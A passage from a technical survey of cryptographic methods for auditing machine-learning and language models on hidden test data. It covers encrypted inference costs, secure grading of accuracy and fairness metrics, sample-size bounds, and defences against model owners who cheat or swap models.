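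TFHE is fast for one number but slow for thousands. In softmax, each score needs an exponential, while each attention head needs only one division. ROSETTA therefore computes the exponentials with CKKS and the divisions with TFHE. For 1,024 scores, the combination took 22 seconds, compared with 44 for CKKS alone and 58 for TFHE alone. A single lookup table is too coarse for division, so ROSETTA uses four, with more entries where the function is steep, and interpolates between entries.

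The next table compares the published times. AR-HE is Kanpak and Unat's system.

| System | Model | Length in tokens | Hardware | Batch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | BERT-based | 128 | graphics processors | – | 37 s per prompt |
| THOR | BERT-base | 128 | one graphics processor | 1 | 10.4 min per prompt |
| MOAI | BERT-base | 128 | one graphics processor | 256 | 2.4 min per prompt |
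| Cachemir, original figure | Llama-3-8B | 64 in prompt, 512 in total | one A100 | 1 | 1.6 min per token |
| Cachemir, as retested for ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B | 512 to 8,192 | one A100 | 1 | 8.2–9.8 min per token |
| ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B | 512 to 8,192 | one A100 | 1 | 5.2–6.8 min per token |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | 32 in prompt | one H100 | 1 | 77 min for the prompt, then 9 min per token |

MOAI's packing and the number of slots determine its batch size. NEXUS also spreads some of its work over a batch. When Yu, Soto and colleagues compare NEXUS with Cachemir, they assume a batch with as many prompts as there are tokens in each prompt.

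The two figures for Cachemir differ by a factor of five for the same model and type of processor. The two papers share three authors, so rivalry doesn't explain the difference. Both papers report 4.25 hours per token on ordinary processors, so the difference must arise on the graphics processor.

Both papers add up the times of separate components instead of timing a complete answer. Llama-3-8B's weights take hundreds of gigabytes once encoded for CKKS, far more than the A100's 80 GB of memory, so a real run would have to move them in and out. An auditor should plan with the slower figure. Kanpak and Unat's projection for Llama-3-8B is even slower, at 26 minutes per token for the bootstraps alone. For Llama-3-70B, their bootstrap count implies about 1.6 hours per token.

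Times per token also don't show how long the prompt takes to process. ROSETTA's figures exclude this time, and Cachemir's spread it over a long answer. If Cachemir's figures divide it equally among the 448 tokens generated in the test, processing the prompt takes about an hour and a half. This would be most of the total time for a multiple-choice question with a one-token answer.

For longer answers, someone also has to choose each token and feed it back into the model. The auditor can decrypt the scores, choose a token and send it back encrypted. Generating 16 tokens with GPT-2 small this way would keep the auditor online for 4.7 hours. AR-HE instead chooses the token under encryption, which adds only about 2% to the owner's computing time. It can choose the wrong token when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Kanpak and Unat tested prompts of 13 different lengths on a tiny model, and the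 encrypted run chose a different token for one of them. They used random weights, so the error rate on a trained model could be quite different.

### Why the auditor should add noise before sharing results

A purely homomorphic system preserves the two-party guarantee because neither side has to trust a third party. As with CryptoNets, even a dishonest owner can't read the test items as long as the auditor is careful with the decrypted results. With CKKS, careless handling of those results can reveal the secret key.

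A simplified ciphertext is a pair of numbers $(a, b)$ with

$$b = m + e - as,$$

where $m$ is the message, $e$ the noise and $s$ the auditor's secret key. To decrypt it, the auditor computes $b + as$ and gets $m + e$. Suppose $a = 5$, $b = 8$ and $s = 7$, so that the result is 43. If the auditor tells the owner this number, the owner can solve $8 + 5s = 43$, find the key and decrypt every test item it has stored. Real ciphertexts contain thousands of such numbers, but the equations are still easy to solve.

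The attack works because CKKS leaves the noise in the result. An exact scheme removes the noise, so the owner can't set up the equation. The auditor can protect itself by adding fresh random noise to a decrypted value before sharing it. If the auditor reports 43 plus a secret number between −1,000 and 1,000, the equation no longer determines $s$. The added noise must be much larger than the noise already in the result, so the result loses some precision.

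Kanpak and Unat avoid the attack by never returning decrypted results to the server. An auditor can do the same by keeping the raw outputs to itself. The risk arises when the auditor sends the owner predictions with exact scores, for example to settle a dispute. The owner also has to hide the noise in the ciphertexts it returns, as in Gazelle.

### A dealer that prepares keys

Interactive protocols take much less work if a third party supplies the random numbers. A dealer can, for example, prepare the Beaver triples, give the auditor and the owner their shares and take no further part. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement in CrypTen, the framework behind MPCFormer. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) puts SIGMA in the same category as MPCFormer.

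SIGMA's dealer also hands out keys for function secret sharing, which splits a function, rather than a number, between two parties. Each party applies its key to the same public input, and the two outputs are shares of the function's value. Neither key alone reveals the function.

Suppose the parties want to know whether a hidden number is negative. They work modulo 8, where 4 to 7 stand for −4 to −1.

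1. Before the run, the dealer picks a random mask, 6. For each possible masked value from 0 to 7, it works out whether the number underneath would be negative and writes down 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0.
2. It gives the auditor eight random bits, 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0. The owner gets 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0, chosen so that the XOR of the two rows is the dealer's row. Both also receive shares of the mask.
3. During the run, the hidden number is −2. The parties add their shares of the mask, exchange the results and both see −2 + 6 = 4.
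4. Each party reads its bit for the value 4. The auditor has 0 and the owner has 1. Their XOR is 1, so the number is negative, but neither party knows this.

A table for 64-bit numbers would be too long to use, so function secret sharing compresses each row into a short key. The comparison then needs one exchange of messages, whereas CrypTFlow2 needs five rounds for 32-bit numbers.

The dealer never sees the masked values, so on its own it learns nothing about the weights or the test items. But if it tells the owner that the mask was 6, the owner subtracts 6 from 4 and recovers −2. The triples have the same weakness, because anyone who knows $a$ can recover $x$ from the revealed difference $x - a$. A dealer that colludes with the owner can expose every test item, and one that colludes with the auditor can expose the weights. This can happen years later if both colluding parties kept their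 records. A dishonest dealer could also hand out faulty keys and spoil the result.

SIGMA thus gives the two-party guarantee only if the dealer is honest and colludes with neither side. The auditor and owner could restore the full guarantee by generating the random material themselves, but they would then have to do much of the work that the dealer saves them.

### Three servers that compute on shares

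In PUMA, three servers run the model, and each holds two of the three shares of every number. For example, 37 could be split into 81, 20 and 36, which add up to 37 modulo 100. One server gets 81 and 20, the next gets 20 and 36, and the last gets 36 and 81. Each server lacks one share, so it learns nothing about the number.

This makes multiplication simple. Suppose $x = 6$ has the shares 1, 2 and 3, and $y = 7$ has the shares 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying the two sums gives nine products, and for each product at least one server holds both factors.

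- The server with the first and second shares computes 1×4 + 2×4 + 1×2 = 14.
- The server with the second and third shares computes 2×2 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 12.
- The server with the third and first shares computes 3×1 + 1×1 + 3×4 = 16.

The total is 42, which is correct. Each server then masks its result and sends it to a neighbour, so that every server again holds two shares. This method needs no triples or encryption. Dong and colleagues used it to run LLaMA-7B at 200 seconds per token for an 8-token prompt, less than half of BumbleBee's time.

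Any two servers together hold all three shares, so they can reconstruct both the weights and the test items. PUMA is secure only if at most one server is corrupt and that server follows the protocol, so it doesn't give the two-party guarantee. The auditor and the owner can each run one server, with an outsider running the third. That outsider can still help the owner read the test items or help the auditor obtain the weights.

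### Who could be the helper

A government AI institute, a standards body or a second evaluator could act as a dealer or run a server. A cloud company is a poor choice if it also hosts the owner's models or has invested in the owner. The helper should have no financial interest in the score and answer to neither side.

If both sides trust an institution completely, they can give it the weights and the test items. It can then run the original model at normal speed, without approximations, and grade free-text answers. Adding cryptography makes sense only if it reduces how much they must trust the institution.

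An outside helper needs less trust than an intermediary that holds everything, particularly if the helper is a dealer. One break-in or dishonest employee at the intermediary can expose everything. A thief who breaks into the dealer's computers finds only random numbers, which are useless without a record of the messages between the auditor and the owner. The auditor and owner should therefore encrypt their connection so that the dealer can't record those messages. A server in PUMA needs more trust than a dealer because it stays online throughout the run and holds shares of the secrets, but a break-in at one server still reveals nothing.

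A helper is therefore useful when each side trusts an institution not to conspire with the other but doubts that it can keep secrets safe. It offers little protection if either side fears that the institution will secretly take sides. For instance, an owner that expects a government institute to pass the model's weights to a competitor has no reason to accept that institute as a dealer.

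## Computing accuracy and fairness without revealing predictions

Secure inference ends with the model's output split between the two parties or encrypted under the auditor's key. If only a score may be revealed, the parties keep the outputs hidden and grade them with a further protocol. Grading takes little computation compared with running the model, but the parties must first agree on which numbers to reveal and how many test items the result needs.

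### Marking one answer

Suppose a multiple-choice item has four options, numbered 0 to 3, with hidden scores of 2.1, 0.4, 3.5 and 1.2. Only the auditor knows that the correct answer is option 2.

1. The parties compare options 0 and 1, and options 2 and 3, using a comparison protocol such as CrypTFlow2's. The results stay hidden. A multiplexer, a small protocol that selects one of two hidden values according to a hidden bit, gives them shares of each winner's score and number.
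2. They compare the two winners, 2.1 and 3.5, and end up with shares of the number 2. This search for the highest score is known as argmax. In arithmetic modulo 4, both parties might hold 3, since 3 + 3 = 6.
3. The auditor subtracts its share from the correct answer and gets 2 − 3 = −1, or 3. The model is right exactly when this number equals the owner's share.
4. One oblivious transfer tests whether they are equal. The owner picks a random number, say 60, and offers 40, 40, 40 and 41 for the values 0 to 3, with the 41 at its own share. The auditor takes the message for 3 and receives 41. Modulo 100, 60 + 41 = 1, so the parties hold shares of a correct mark. If the model had been wrong, the auditor would have received 40, and the sum would have been 0.

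Each party then adds its shares for all the items, using a modulus larger than the number of items. The owner sends its total to the auditor, who adds the two totals to get the number of correct answers. Both parties know the number of items, so the auditor can work out the percentage without a secure division.

*SafeStats* (Liu, You et al., 2026) lists the communication each of these building blocks needs. A 32-bit comparison takes at most about 4,500 bits and a multiplexer takes 320, so marking a four-option multiple-choice question takes about 2 kB. Marking a prediction from an image classifier with 1,000 classes takes 999 comparisons, or about 0.65 MB. Running the model takes far more communication, at 2.3 GB for one image on ResNet50 with Cheetah and 6.4 GB for one BERT-base prompt with BumbleBee.

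Fully homomorphic systems can use the same marking protocol. The owner first masks the encrypted scores, as in Gazelle, so that each party holds one share. Both parties have to be online for the marking, but not for the inference.

### Counting by group

A fairness audit needs separate totals for each group. Segal and colleagues let the owner know which positions in the test set belong to which group, so each party adds up its shares group by group. The owner learns the group sizes but nothing else about the items.

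A malicious owner who knows the positions of each group's items could tamper with the computation for one group only. Revealing the positions is therefore safe only if the protocol detects such tampering. Segal and colleagues assume that it does, and VerifyML, a later system, is designed to detect it. If the protocol cannot detect tampering, the auditor can keep the group labels secret and enter each as a hidden bit. Multiplying a mark by this bit takes one more small oblivious transfer per item.

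These totals are enough to compute the error-rate gap, but other definitions of fairness need different counts. For a model that approves or refuses loans, demographic parity compares the proportion of applicants the model approves in each group, whether or not the decisions are correct. Equalised odds compares the proportion it approves in each group among applicants who should get a loan (the true positive rate) and, separately, among those who shouldn't (the false positive rate).

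*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) computes all the counts for equalised odds with four multiplications per item and class. Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant should get the loan, $p$ be 1 if the model approves it and $a$ be 1 if the applicant is in the protected group. The products $yp$, $ya$, $pa$ and $ypa$ are enough. For example, $pa - ypa$ is 1 only for a wrongly approved applicant in the protected group. In a two-party audit, the auditor knows both $y$ and $a$, so it can compute $ya$ without the owner, which leaves three multiplications.

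Two lines of the published pseudocode add the unprotected group's false positives and true negatives to the protected group's running totals. This looks like a misprint, so anyone implementing the method from the pseudocode should check it first.

### When division is necessary

Computing a rate requires division, which is slow on hidden numbers. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) call it "prohibitively expensive" and cut the number of examples in their datasets to a power of two, so that they can divide by shifting bits.

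A pass-or-fail check doesn't need division. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the numbers of errors in two groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the group sizes, and $\tau$ the largest gap that passes. Multiplying both sides by $n_1 n_2$ turns

$$\left|\frac{e_1}{n_1} - \frac{e_2}{n_2}\right| \le \tau \quad\text{into}\quad |e_1 n_2 - e_2 n_1| \le \tau\, n_1 n_2.$$

Even if the protocol must reveal the gap itself, the auditor can usually avoid a secure division because it knows the group sizes. It can compute $1/n_1$ and $1/n_2$ locally and enter them as secret inputs. This also works for demographic parity and equalised odds, because their denominators depend only on the test set.

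The protocol must divide to output a ratio of two hidden counts, such as the proportion of approved applicants who should have been approved. The denominator in this example is the number of approvals, which depends on the model. PrivFair divides for every rate because it is also designed for outside servers, which don't know the group sizes.

### From counts to a pass or fail

Suppose an audit covers 4,000 applicants from group 1 and 3,600 from group 2, and the model passes if the groups' error rates differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The model makes 200 errors in group 1 and 252 in group 2, so the error rates are 5% and 7%. The parties hold only secret shares of the two error counts.

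The two parties compute shares of 200 × 3,600 = 720,000 and 252 × 4,000 = 1,008,000. The difference is 288,000. To avoid the fraction 0.05, they multiply the difference by 20 and compare the result, 5,760,000, with 4,000 × 3,600 = 14,400,000. The result is smaller, so the model passes. These numbers fit in a signed 32-bit integer, but two groups of 50,000 would produce a product of 2.5 billion, which would overflow it.

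With more than two groups, the parties check every pair, or 4,950 pairs for 100 groups. They combine the results with AND gates so that the protocol outputs only one bit.

The parties could also stop earlier and reveal more:

| Output | What the auditor sees | What it can do with this |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 7,600 decisions | examine mistakes and compute any metric |
| Marks | 7,600 right-or-wrong bits | find the items the model fails on |
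| Counts | 200 of 4,000 and 252 of 3,600 | compute both rates, the gap and the margin of error |
| Gap | 2 percentage points | compare models |
| Bit | pass | issue a certificate |

Segal and colleagues release only the bit, but mention that revealing the marks would simplify the secure computation. For most audits, the counts are probably the best compromise. Releasing them takes less secure computation than releasing the bit, and lets the auditor check how certain the result is. With the bit alone, a model with a gap of 4.9 points looks the same as one with a gap of 0.1, and nobody can apply a different pass mark later. Even the bit reveals some information, especially over repeated audits.

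### How many items each group needs

The measured gap differs from the true gap because the test set is only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error without any assumption about the model. If the auditor draws $m$ independent items from a group, the probability that the measured error rate is off by more than $t$ is at most

$$2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

To keep the error in the gap below 0.05, it is enough that each of the two rates is off by at most $t = 0.025$. Two groups give two chances of failure, so the total probability of failure is at most $4e^{-2mt^2}$. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, so

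$$m \ge \frac{\ln 80}{2 \times 0.025^2} \approx 3{,}506.$$

The audit in the example meets this requirement. It measured a gap of 2 points, so the true gap is probably no more than 7. With a pass mark of 5 points for the measured gap, the certificate can state only that the true gap is below 10.

Segal and colleagues give a similar bound. A model has a true gap below $\epsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$ if the measured gap $E$ is below $\epsilon$ and every group has at least

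$$\frac{2}{(\epsilon - E)^2}\ln\frac{2|G||Y|}{\delta}$$

items, where $|G|$ is the number of groups and $|Y|$ the number of possible answers. For two groups, two answers, $\epsilon - E = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 4,061. The only difference from 3,506 is the factor $|Y|$, which isn't needed for plain error rates.

The bound requires more test items when the measured gap is close to the limit. To show that a model with a measured gap of 2 points has a true gap below 5, the auditor would need about 11,300 items per group. The number needed per group grows slowly with the number of groups, but the total grows quickly. Segal and colleagues estimate that 100 groups need about 6,800 items each at 80% confidence. They use a slightly different formula for this estimate, and their main formula gives about 6,100. With either figure, the audit would need more than 600,000 secure predictions.

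An auditor with exactly two groups can use fewer test items by applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the rates. The bound is then $2e^{-m\epsilon^2}$, where $m$ is the number of items per group and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the gap, and 1,476 items per group are enough whatever the error rates are. If both error rates are around 5%, the usual normal approximation gives about 150 per group. Since each item may take gigabytes of traffic, the choice of statistical method can affect total traffic more than the choice of protocol does.

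Small groups were the main obstacle in Segal and colleagues' tests, which used 95% confidence. A face classifier trained on the UTKFace dataset had a measured gap of 1.2 points but failed certification at a limit of 5 points because the test set was too small. In LFW, another face dataset, the minority group had 559 photographs, enough to certify only a limit of 20 points. Certifying equalised odds requires at least twice as many items as certifying the error-rate gap, because it splits each group by correct answer.

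The tests also confirmed that a model can have high overall accuracy despite a fairness gap. Training a model on fewer examples from a minority group in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, lowered its accuracy only from 97.6% to 97.0% but widened the gap from 0.7 to 3.4 points.

These bounds assume that the items are independent of one another and of the model. If the auditor writes 3,500 items by changing the names in 100 templates, those items carry much less information than 3,500 independent ones. If the owner knows the items in advance, the bounds don't apply. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built models that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new data from the same source. They found six of nine published certification schemes at least partly open to such attacks, because the owner could see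 the audit data or the audit used no data. Keeping the test items hidden prevents these attacks, provided the auditor doesn't reuse items the owner has learned about.

Segal and colleagues also propose a test for public data, which randomly crops and rotates images and blurs them with noise after the owner has fixed its model. It assumes that unfair models behave differently on the altered images, an assumption that tests on hidden data don't need.

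### Three published designs

*Blind Justice* keeps users' group labels secret even from the regulator. Each user splits labels such as ethnicity into two shares, one for the owner and one for the regulator, and the regulator sees the rest of the user's data in plain text. The protocol uses no extra server, but users must trust the owner and the regulator not to collude.

The fairness criterion is the p% rule, which requires the lower of two groups' approval rates to be at least p% of the higher one. Checking it took between 250 and 827 milliseconds on a laptop for datasets of 512 to 65,536 people. These times cover only the online phase.

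The check is fast because it handles only linear models and doesn't compute individual decisions. It multiplies the weights by a table that measures how each feature varies with the group label, then tests whether the result is close enough to zero. But an owner could pass by dividing all the model's weights by a large enough number, which doesn't change a linear classifier's decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues noticed that one of their training methods passed the check merely by shrinking the weights. The auditor should therefore count actual decisions.

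The certification protocol of Segal and colleagues also requires only the model owner and the regulator. The regulator calculates the minimum group size and stops if its test set is too small. The secure computation then runs the model on every item, scores the answers, adds up the scores by group, and outputs a bit showing whether the model passed, together with a hash of the model. If the model passes, the regulator signs the hash so that customers can later check which model they are using.

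Segal and colleagues estimate the work in AND gates rather than timing a secure run. Inference is by far the largest part, and hashing the weights adds about 25%. They warn that this percentage would be higher with a more efficient inference protocol.

PrivFair is the only one of the three with measured times for a complete fairness audit. It runs either between the two parties alone or on three outside servers, at most one of which may be corrupt. Pentyala and colleagues tested a credit model with 47 parameters on 200 applicants, and an image model with 1.48 million parameters on 56 pictures of faces showing seven emotions. The times below, which include the offline phase, are for demographic parity on the credit model and equalised odds on the image model. The last column scales the image audit up to two groups of 3,506, assuming that time grows in proportion to the size of the test set,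 as Pentyala and colleagues expect.

| Computing parties | Security | Credit model | Image model | 7,012 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor and owner | semi-honest | 3.3 s | 5,866 s | 8.5 days |
| Auditor and owner | malicious | 239 s | 42,745 s | 62 days |
| Three servers | semi-honest | 1.4 s | 30 s | 1 hour |
| Three servers | malicious | 6.4 s | 199 s | 7 hours |

In the slowest image audit, inference took 42,516 seconds and computing the fairness metric took 229, about 0.5% of the total, so the choice of metric hardly affects the running time. The audit used 56 images, which is enough to measure running time but provides almost no evidence about fairness, because there are only four images on average for each combination of emotion and gender.

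### Metrics that need sorting

Some metrics use the model's confidence as well as its final answer. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The usual way to compute it is to sort all the items by score, which takes many comparisons when the scores are hidden. According to *ORQ* (2025), the communication for sorting $n$ items grows at least as fast as $n \log^2 n$ with secure versions of quicksort and radix sort, and $n \log^3 n$ with older sorting networks.

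*ppAURORA* (Ünal, Pfeifer and Akgün, 2021) computes the exact AUC with three servers. On predictions for leukaemia patients, the AUC was 0.693 with and without encryption. Sorting took most of the time, and the total time grew roughly with the square of the number of items. After sorting, the protocol needs only one division.

Liu and colleagues report that ranking 4,096 hidden numbers takes more than 18 minutes with earlier two-party protocols, which they consider impractical. In an audit, this delay is minor because running 4,096 short prompts through BERT-base with BumbleBee would take more than three weeks on a 100 Mbps connection.

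Instead of sorting the scores, an auditor can also round them to, say, 100 levels and count the positive and negative items at each level. The AUC of the rounded scores can then be computed from these counts by addition and multiplication. To count without revealing the levels, Liu and colleagues start with a row such as 1 0 0 0 0 for each item and rotate it by the item's hidden level. Level 2 gives 0 0 1 0 0, and adding up the rows for all items gives the counts. This method was 4 to 7.9 times faster than testing each item against every level.

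The same method works for calibration, which measures whether predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The parties count the items and the correct answers at each confidence level. They also have to run softmax on the model's raw scores to get the confidences, whereas argmax works on the raw scores directly.

### Multiple-choice and free-text answers

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for being the next token. For a multiple-choice question, the parties can use only the logits for "A", "B", "C" and "D", and mark the item as in the first example. This takes three comparisons, whereas finding the best of 50,257 tokens takes 50,256. The owner can also skip the final multiplication for the other tokens.

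This method measures which answer option the model ranks highest, even if the deployed model would have refused to answer or written something else. If refusals matter, the parties need to compute the argmax over the whole vocabulary. They also have to agree on the exact tokens for the options, because many models use different tokens for "A" with and without a leading space.

Free-text answers are much harder to grade, and there are three ways to do it. The simplest is to reveal the answers to the auditor. In Trask and colleagues' enclave trial of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the evaluator decrypted the outputs and its own staff judged them. This works for any kind of question, but the auditor receives the model's full text.

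String rules keep the answers hidden. For example, the protocol can check whether a five-token correct answer appears anywhere in a 20-token response. The answer could start at any of 16 positions, so the check takes 80 equality tests and some AND gates, or about 18 kB using the figures from Liu and colleagues. But a search for "42" misses "forty-two" and accepts "the answer is not 42". String rules are therefore suitable only when the prompt can force a fixed format, such as a number or a single word.

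The third way is to run a second language model securely as a judge. It reads the question, the correct answer and the hidden response, and outputs one token for right or wrong, which should take less time than generating a long response. If the judge's weights are public, each party can multiply its own shares by them without communication. This would reduce traffic only slightly, because the nonlinear functions account for nearly all of it in systems such as BOLT. The judge should also use the same tokens as the audited model, since converting hidden text between token sets would need a separate protocol.

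The auditor can't check the judge's grades on the hidden responses, so before the audit both sides should compare the judge's grades with human grades on public questions and agree on a margin for its errors. For questions that a judge or string-matching rule can't grade reliably enough, the owner has to let the auditor read the answers.

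## Holding a dishonest model owner to the right model

So far, the scoring methods assume that the owner runs the agreed protocol on the agreed model. An owner that wants a better score can cheat in three ways:

- It can depart from the protocol during the run, to change answers or to read the test items.
- It can follow the protocol but enter a different model.
- It can enter the right model, pass the audit and then deploy another one.

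Security against semi-honest parties prevents none of these. Full malicious security prevents only the first, because even the ideal trusted party would accept a false model as input.

### Cheating without a wrong answer

*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a malicious owner can read hidden values in Delphi while every answer stays correct. In the earlier example, the parties held 10 and 11 as shares of a layer's output. The garbled circuit added them, applied ReLU and subtracted the auditor's mask of 30, so the owner received −9 and learned nothing. But the owner builds the circuit, so it can make both keys for every bit of the mask stand for 0. The circuit then subtracts 0, and the owner receives 21. The auditor doesn't notice the change because it handles only keys it can't interpret.

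The auditor's later shares are still based on a mask of 30, which would make the final answer wrong. The owner avoids this by setting the last layer's weights to zero, computing the correct answer from the values it has read, and adding that answer to its own share.

CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah use oblivious transfer instead of garbled circuits, but Chen and colleagues argue that both systems are vulnerable too. In a common semi-honest version of oblivious transfer, the receiver sends two public keys and should know the private key for only one. A malicious receiver can generate both key pairs and decrypt both messages.

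An owner that can read the test items can also fake the audit score. For instance, it could enter first-layer weights that copy the input, which would let it recover a test image. It could then show the image to a better model or a person and return the answer it gets.

### Authenticated shares

To detect tampering, the auditor picks a secret key $\alpha$. For every hidden value $x$, the parties hold shares of both $x$ and $\alpha x$. For example, if the arithmetic is modulo 101, the key is 7 and the hidden value is 5, they hold shares of 5 and of 35.

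| Value | Owner's share | Auditor's share | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 20 | 86 | 5 |
| $7x$ | 60 | 76 | 35 |

If the owner changes its 20 to 23, the hidden value becomes 8. The auditor then expects 7 × 8 = 56 in the second row but finds 35. To hide the change, the owner would also have to add 3 × 7 = 21 to its 60, but it can't calculate the 21 without the key. A guess has a 1 in 101 chance of being right, or less than one in eight trillion with a 44-bit modulus.

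The parties can add authenticated values by adding both kinds of share. To multiply them, they use Beaver triples whose three numbers are also authenticated.

One check at the end covers all the values. For each value, the parties compute shares of the discrepancy, which is zero if nobody has cheated. They multiply each discrepancy by a random number the auditor picks, add the results and see whether the total is zero. The random numbers keep errors from cancelling out. Discrepancies of 3 and −3 add up to 0, but with multipliers of 4 and 9 the total is 12 − 27 = −15.

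### VerifyML and Conan

*VerifyML* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses authenticated shares for fairness audits with a malicious owner and a semi-honest auditor. Because the auditor is assumed to follow the protocol, it can keep the whole key and do most of the encrypted work. If either side might cheat, they have to split the key between them, which makes the protocol much slower. The auditor receives every prediction and computes the fairness gap itself.

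For the activations, the auditor builds the garbled circuits and the owner evaluates them. The owner can't forge an output key, but it could enter a different share from the one it received from the previous layer. The parties therefore derive a second copy of $\alpha x$ from the circuit's output, and the final check compares it with the first copy.

The following measurements are for one test item on a local network. LeNet, a small neural network, was trained on coloured digits, and Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on celebrity photographs.

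| Network | Offline time | Online time | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 92.9 s | 1.0 s | 264 MB |
| ResNet-18 | 31.7 hours | 5.5 s | 258 GB |

At these rates, an audit of 1,000 items would take about 26 hours on LeNet and 3.6 years on ResNet-18, unless the parties added machines. Xu and colleagues' claim that VerifyML beats Delphi applies only to the online phase.

VerifyML's offline phase is slow because the auditor can't trust the owner to multiply by the right weights. The auditor therefore multiplies two encrypted tables, which takes far more computation than Gazelle's method, where the owner multiplies ciphertexts by weights it knows.

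Conan lets the owner do the multiplication and then prove the result correct with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The proof is short because it can use a random combination of the rows in place of the whole table of weights. Suppose the rows are (2, −1) and (1, 4), the input is (3, 5) and the owner reports the outputs 1 and 23.

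1. The auditor picks random multipliers, say 3 and 2.
2. The combined row is 3 × (2, −1) + 2 × (1, 4) = (8, 5), and its product with the input is 24 + 25 = 49.
3. The combined output is 3 × 1 + 2 × 23 = 49, so the check passes. If the owner had reported 24 instead of 23, the combined output would have been 51.

In Conan, the weights and outputs stay hidden during this check, and the input is the owner's share of the layer's input.

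Conan took 75.7 seconds to process one CIFAR-10 image over a wide-area connection using a single processor thread, so an audit of 1,000 images would take about 21 hours at that rate. On a local network, one image took 43.5 seconds, compared with Gazelle's 12.9 seconds for what appears to be the same neural network. The two systems ran on different machines, but protection against a malicious owner seems to make inference on a small neural network only a few times slower.

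Conan also lets the owner prove the model's accuracy on a test set that the client chooses. The owner has to see the test set to do this, so an auditor with hidden items should use only Conan's secure inference.

### Mixing in questions with known answers

*Fusion* is designed to get the same protection from an ordinary semi-honest protocol. The auditor makes several copies of each hidden item, adds public items with known answers and shuffles everything. After the run, it checks that the model did well enough on the public items and that all copies of each hidden item got the same answer.

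If the owner can't tell the items apart, it can change an answer unnoticed only by picking every copy of that item and nothing else. With 3 hidden items, 2 copies of each and 2 public items, there are 28 ways to pick two of the eight entries, and only 3 of them are matching pairs. The owner's chance is therefore 3 in 28. In general, with $R$ hidden items, $B$ copies of each and $T$ public items, the chance of changing $i$ items unnoticed is

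$$\binom{R}{i} \bigg/ \binom{RB+T}{iB}.$$

With 1,000 hidden items, three copies of each, and 100 public items, the owner's best chance of cheating undetected is about one in five million. The parties would have to run the model 3,100 times instead of 1,000.

*Fusion* reports 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB of traffic for ResNet50 over a wide-area connection, less than a semi-honest run with CrypTFlow2 needs. Repeating items can't lower these figures, so the saving must come from the underlying protocol. The traffic is about 4.7 times that of one run with Cheetah.

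This method's weakness is that it assumes the owner can't tell the items apart. As Chen and colleagues point out, a malicious owner can steal the inputs of a semi-honest protocol and still return correct results, which pass every check. The privacy proof in *Fusion* reuses the semi-honest protocol's guarantee, which doesn't hold for an owner that departs from the protocol. An owner that reads the items can also recognise the copies and the public items, so the formula no longer applies. The method therefore can't replace authenticated shares for hidden test data.

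It also can't detect a false model if the owner uses it consistently and it does well on the public items, which the owner can train it on in advance.

### Malicious security for language models

Protecting against malicious parties makes language models even harder to run securely. Chen and colleagues say that Conan could run transformers in principle, but each exponential, division or reciprocal square root takes roughly 3,000 to 11,000 gates in a logic circuit. BERT-base computes about 2.4 million exponentials for a 128-token prompt. At 32 bytes per gate, the exponentials alone would require more than 200 GB of traffic, compared with 6.4 GB for a whole semi-honest run with BumbleBee.

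*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a maliciously secure system for large language models. The communication it needs to compute nonlinear functions grows in proportion to the number of parties, rather than with the square of that number as in earlier systems of this kind. Lv and colleagues report that it runs up to 18.9 times faster than earlier frameworks such as MP-SPDZ.

A two-party audit would benefit less from this, because the difference between the two growth rates matters mainly in larger groups. SMASH looks more useful if several institutions take part as helpers.

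### Linking the audited model to the deployed one

The owner can bind itself to one model by publishing a commitment to the weights before the audit. The parties then have to check that the weights used in the secure computation match the commitment.

The obvious method is to hash the weights inside the secure computation, which Segal and colleagues estimated adds 25%. For a language model, it could add much more. A standard circuit for SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 22,600 AND gates for every 64 bytes. BERT-base's 110 million weights take up 440 MB at 32 bits each, so hashing them requires about 155 billion gates. With garbled circuits, this would generate about 5 TB of traffic, compared with 6.4 TB for running 1,000 prompts with BumbleBee.

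But the owner knows all the weights, so it can compute the hash alone and prove in zero knowledge that the result is right. QuickSilver, the proof system in Conan, sends about one bit per AND gate, or roughly 20 GB for BERT-base. The parties need only one such proof per audit, so it would add well under 1% to the traffic for 1,000 prompts.

The proof has to refer to the same authenticated weights that the parties use for inference. BumbleBee doesn't authenticate the weights, so an owner could prove the hash of one model and run another. Conan links the proof to the weights used for inference, but its built-in commitment depends on the auditor's secret key, so customers can't check it. The owner would have to add a public hash for them to check.

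After the audit, the owner can attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, showing that the committed model produced it from the customer's question. Luck and colleagues describe this as the standard way to prevent the owner from switching models. The owner sees the question, as it would in normal use. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software it runs, is another way to link an answer to the committed model.

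Proving every answer would be too slow for most services, but random checks are enough to catch frequent substitution. If the owner uses another model for 1% of questions, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should pose as an ordinary customer and request the proof only after it has the answer, because otherwise the owner could use the committed model just for the checks.

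The commitment should cover everything that affects the answers. For a language model, this includes the system prompt, any filters and the sampling settings. The owner also needs to commit to the rule for converting the weights to fixed-point numbers, because the proof may use different arithmetic from the deployed model. Any later fine-tuning changes the weights, so it requires a new commitment and a new audit.

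### Commitment first, test items second

A commitment alone doesn't stop the cheating that Luck and colleagues demonstrated, because an owner who has already seen the audit data can commit to a model that passes the audit but fails on fresh data.

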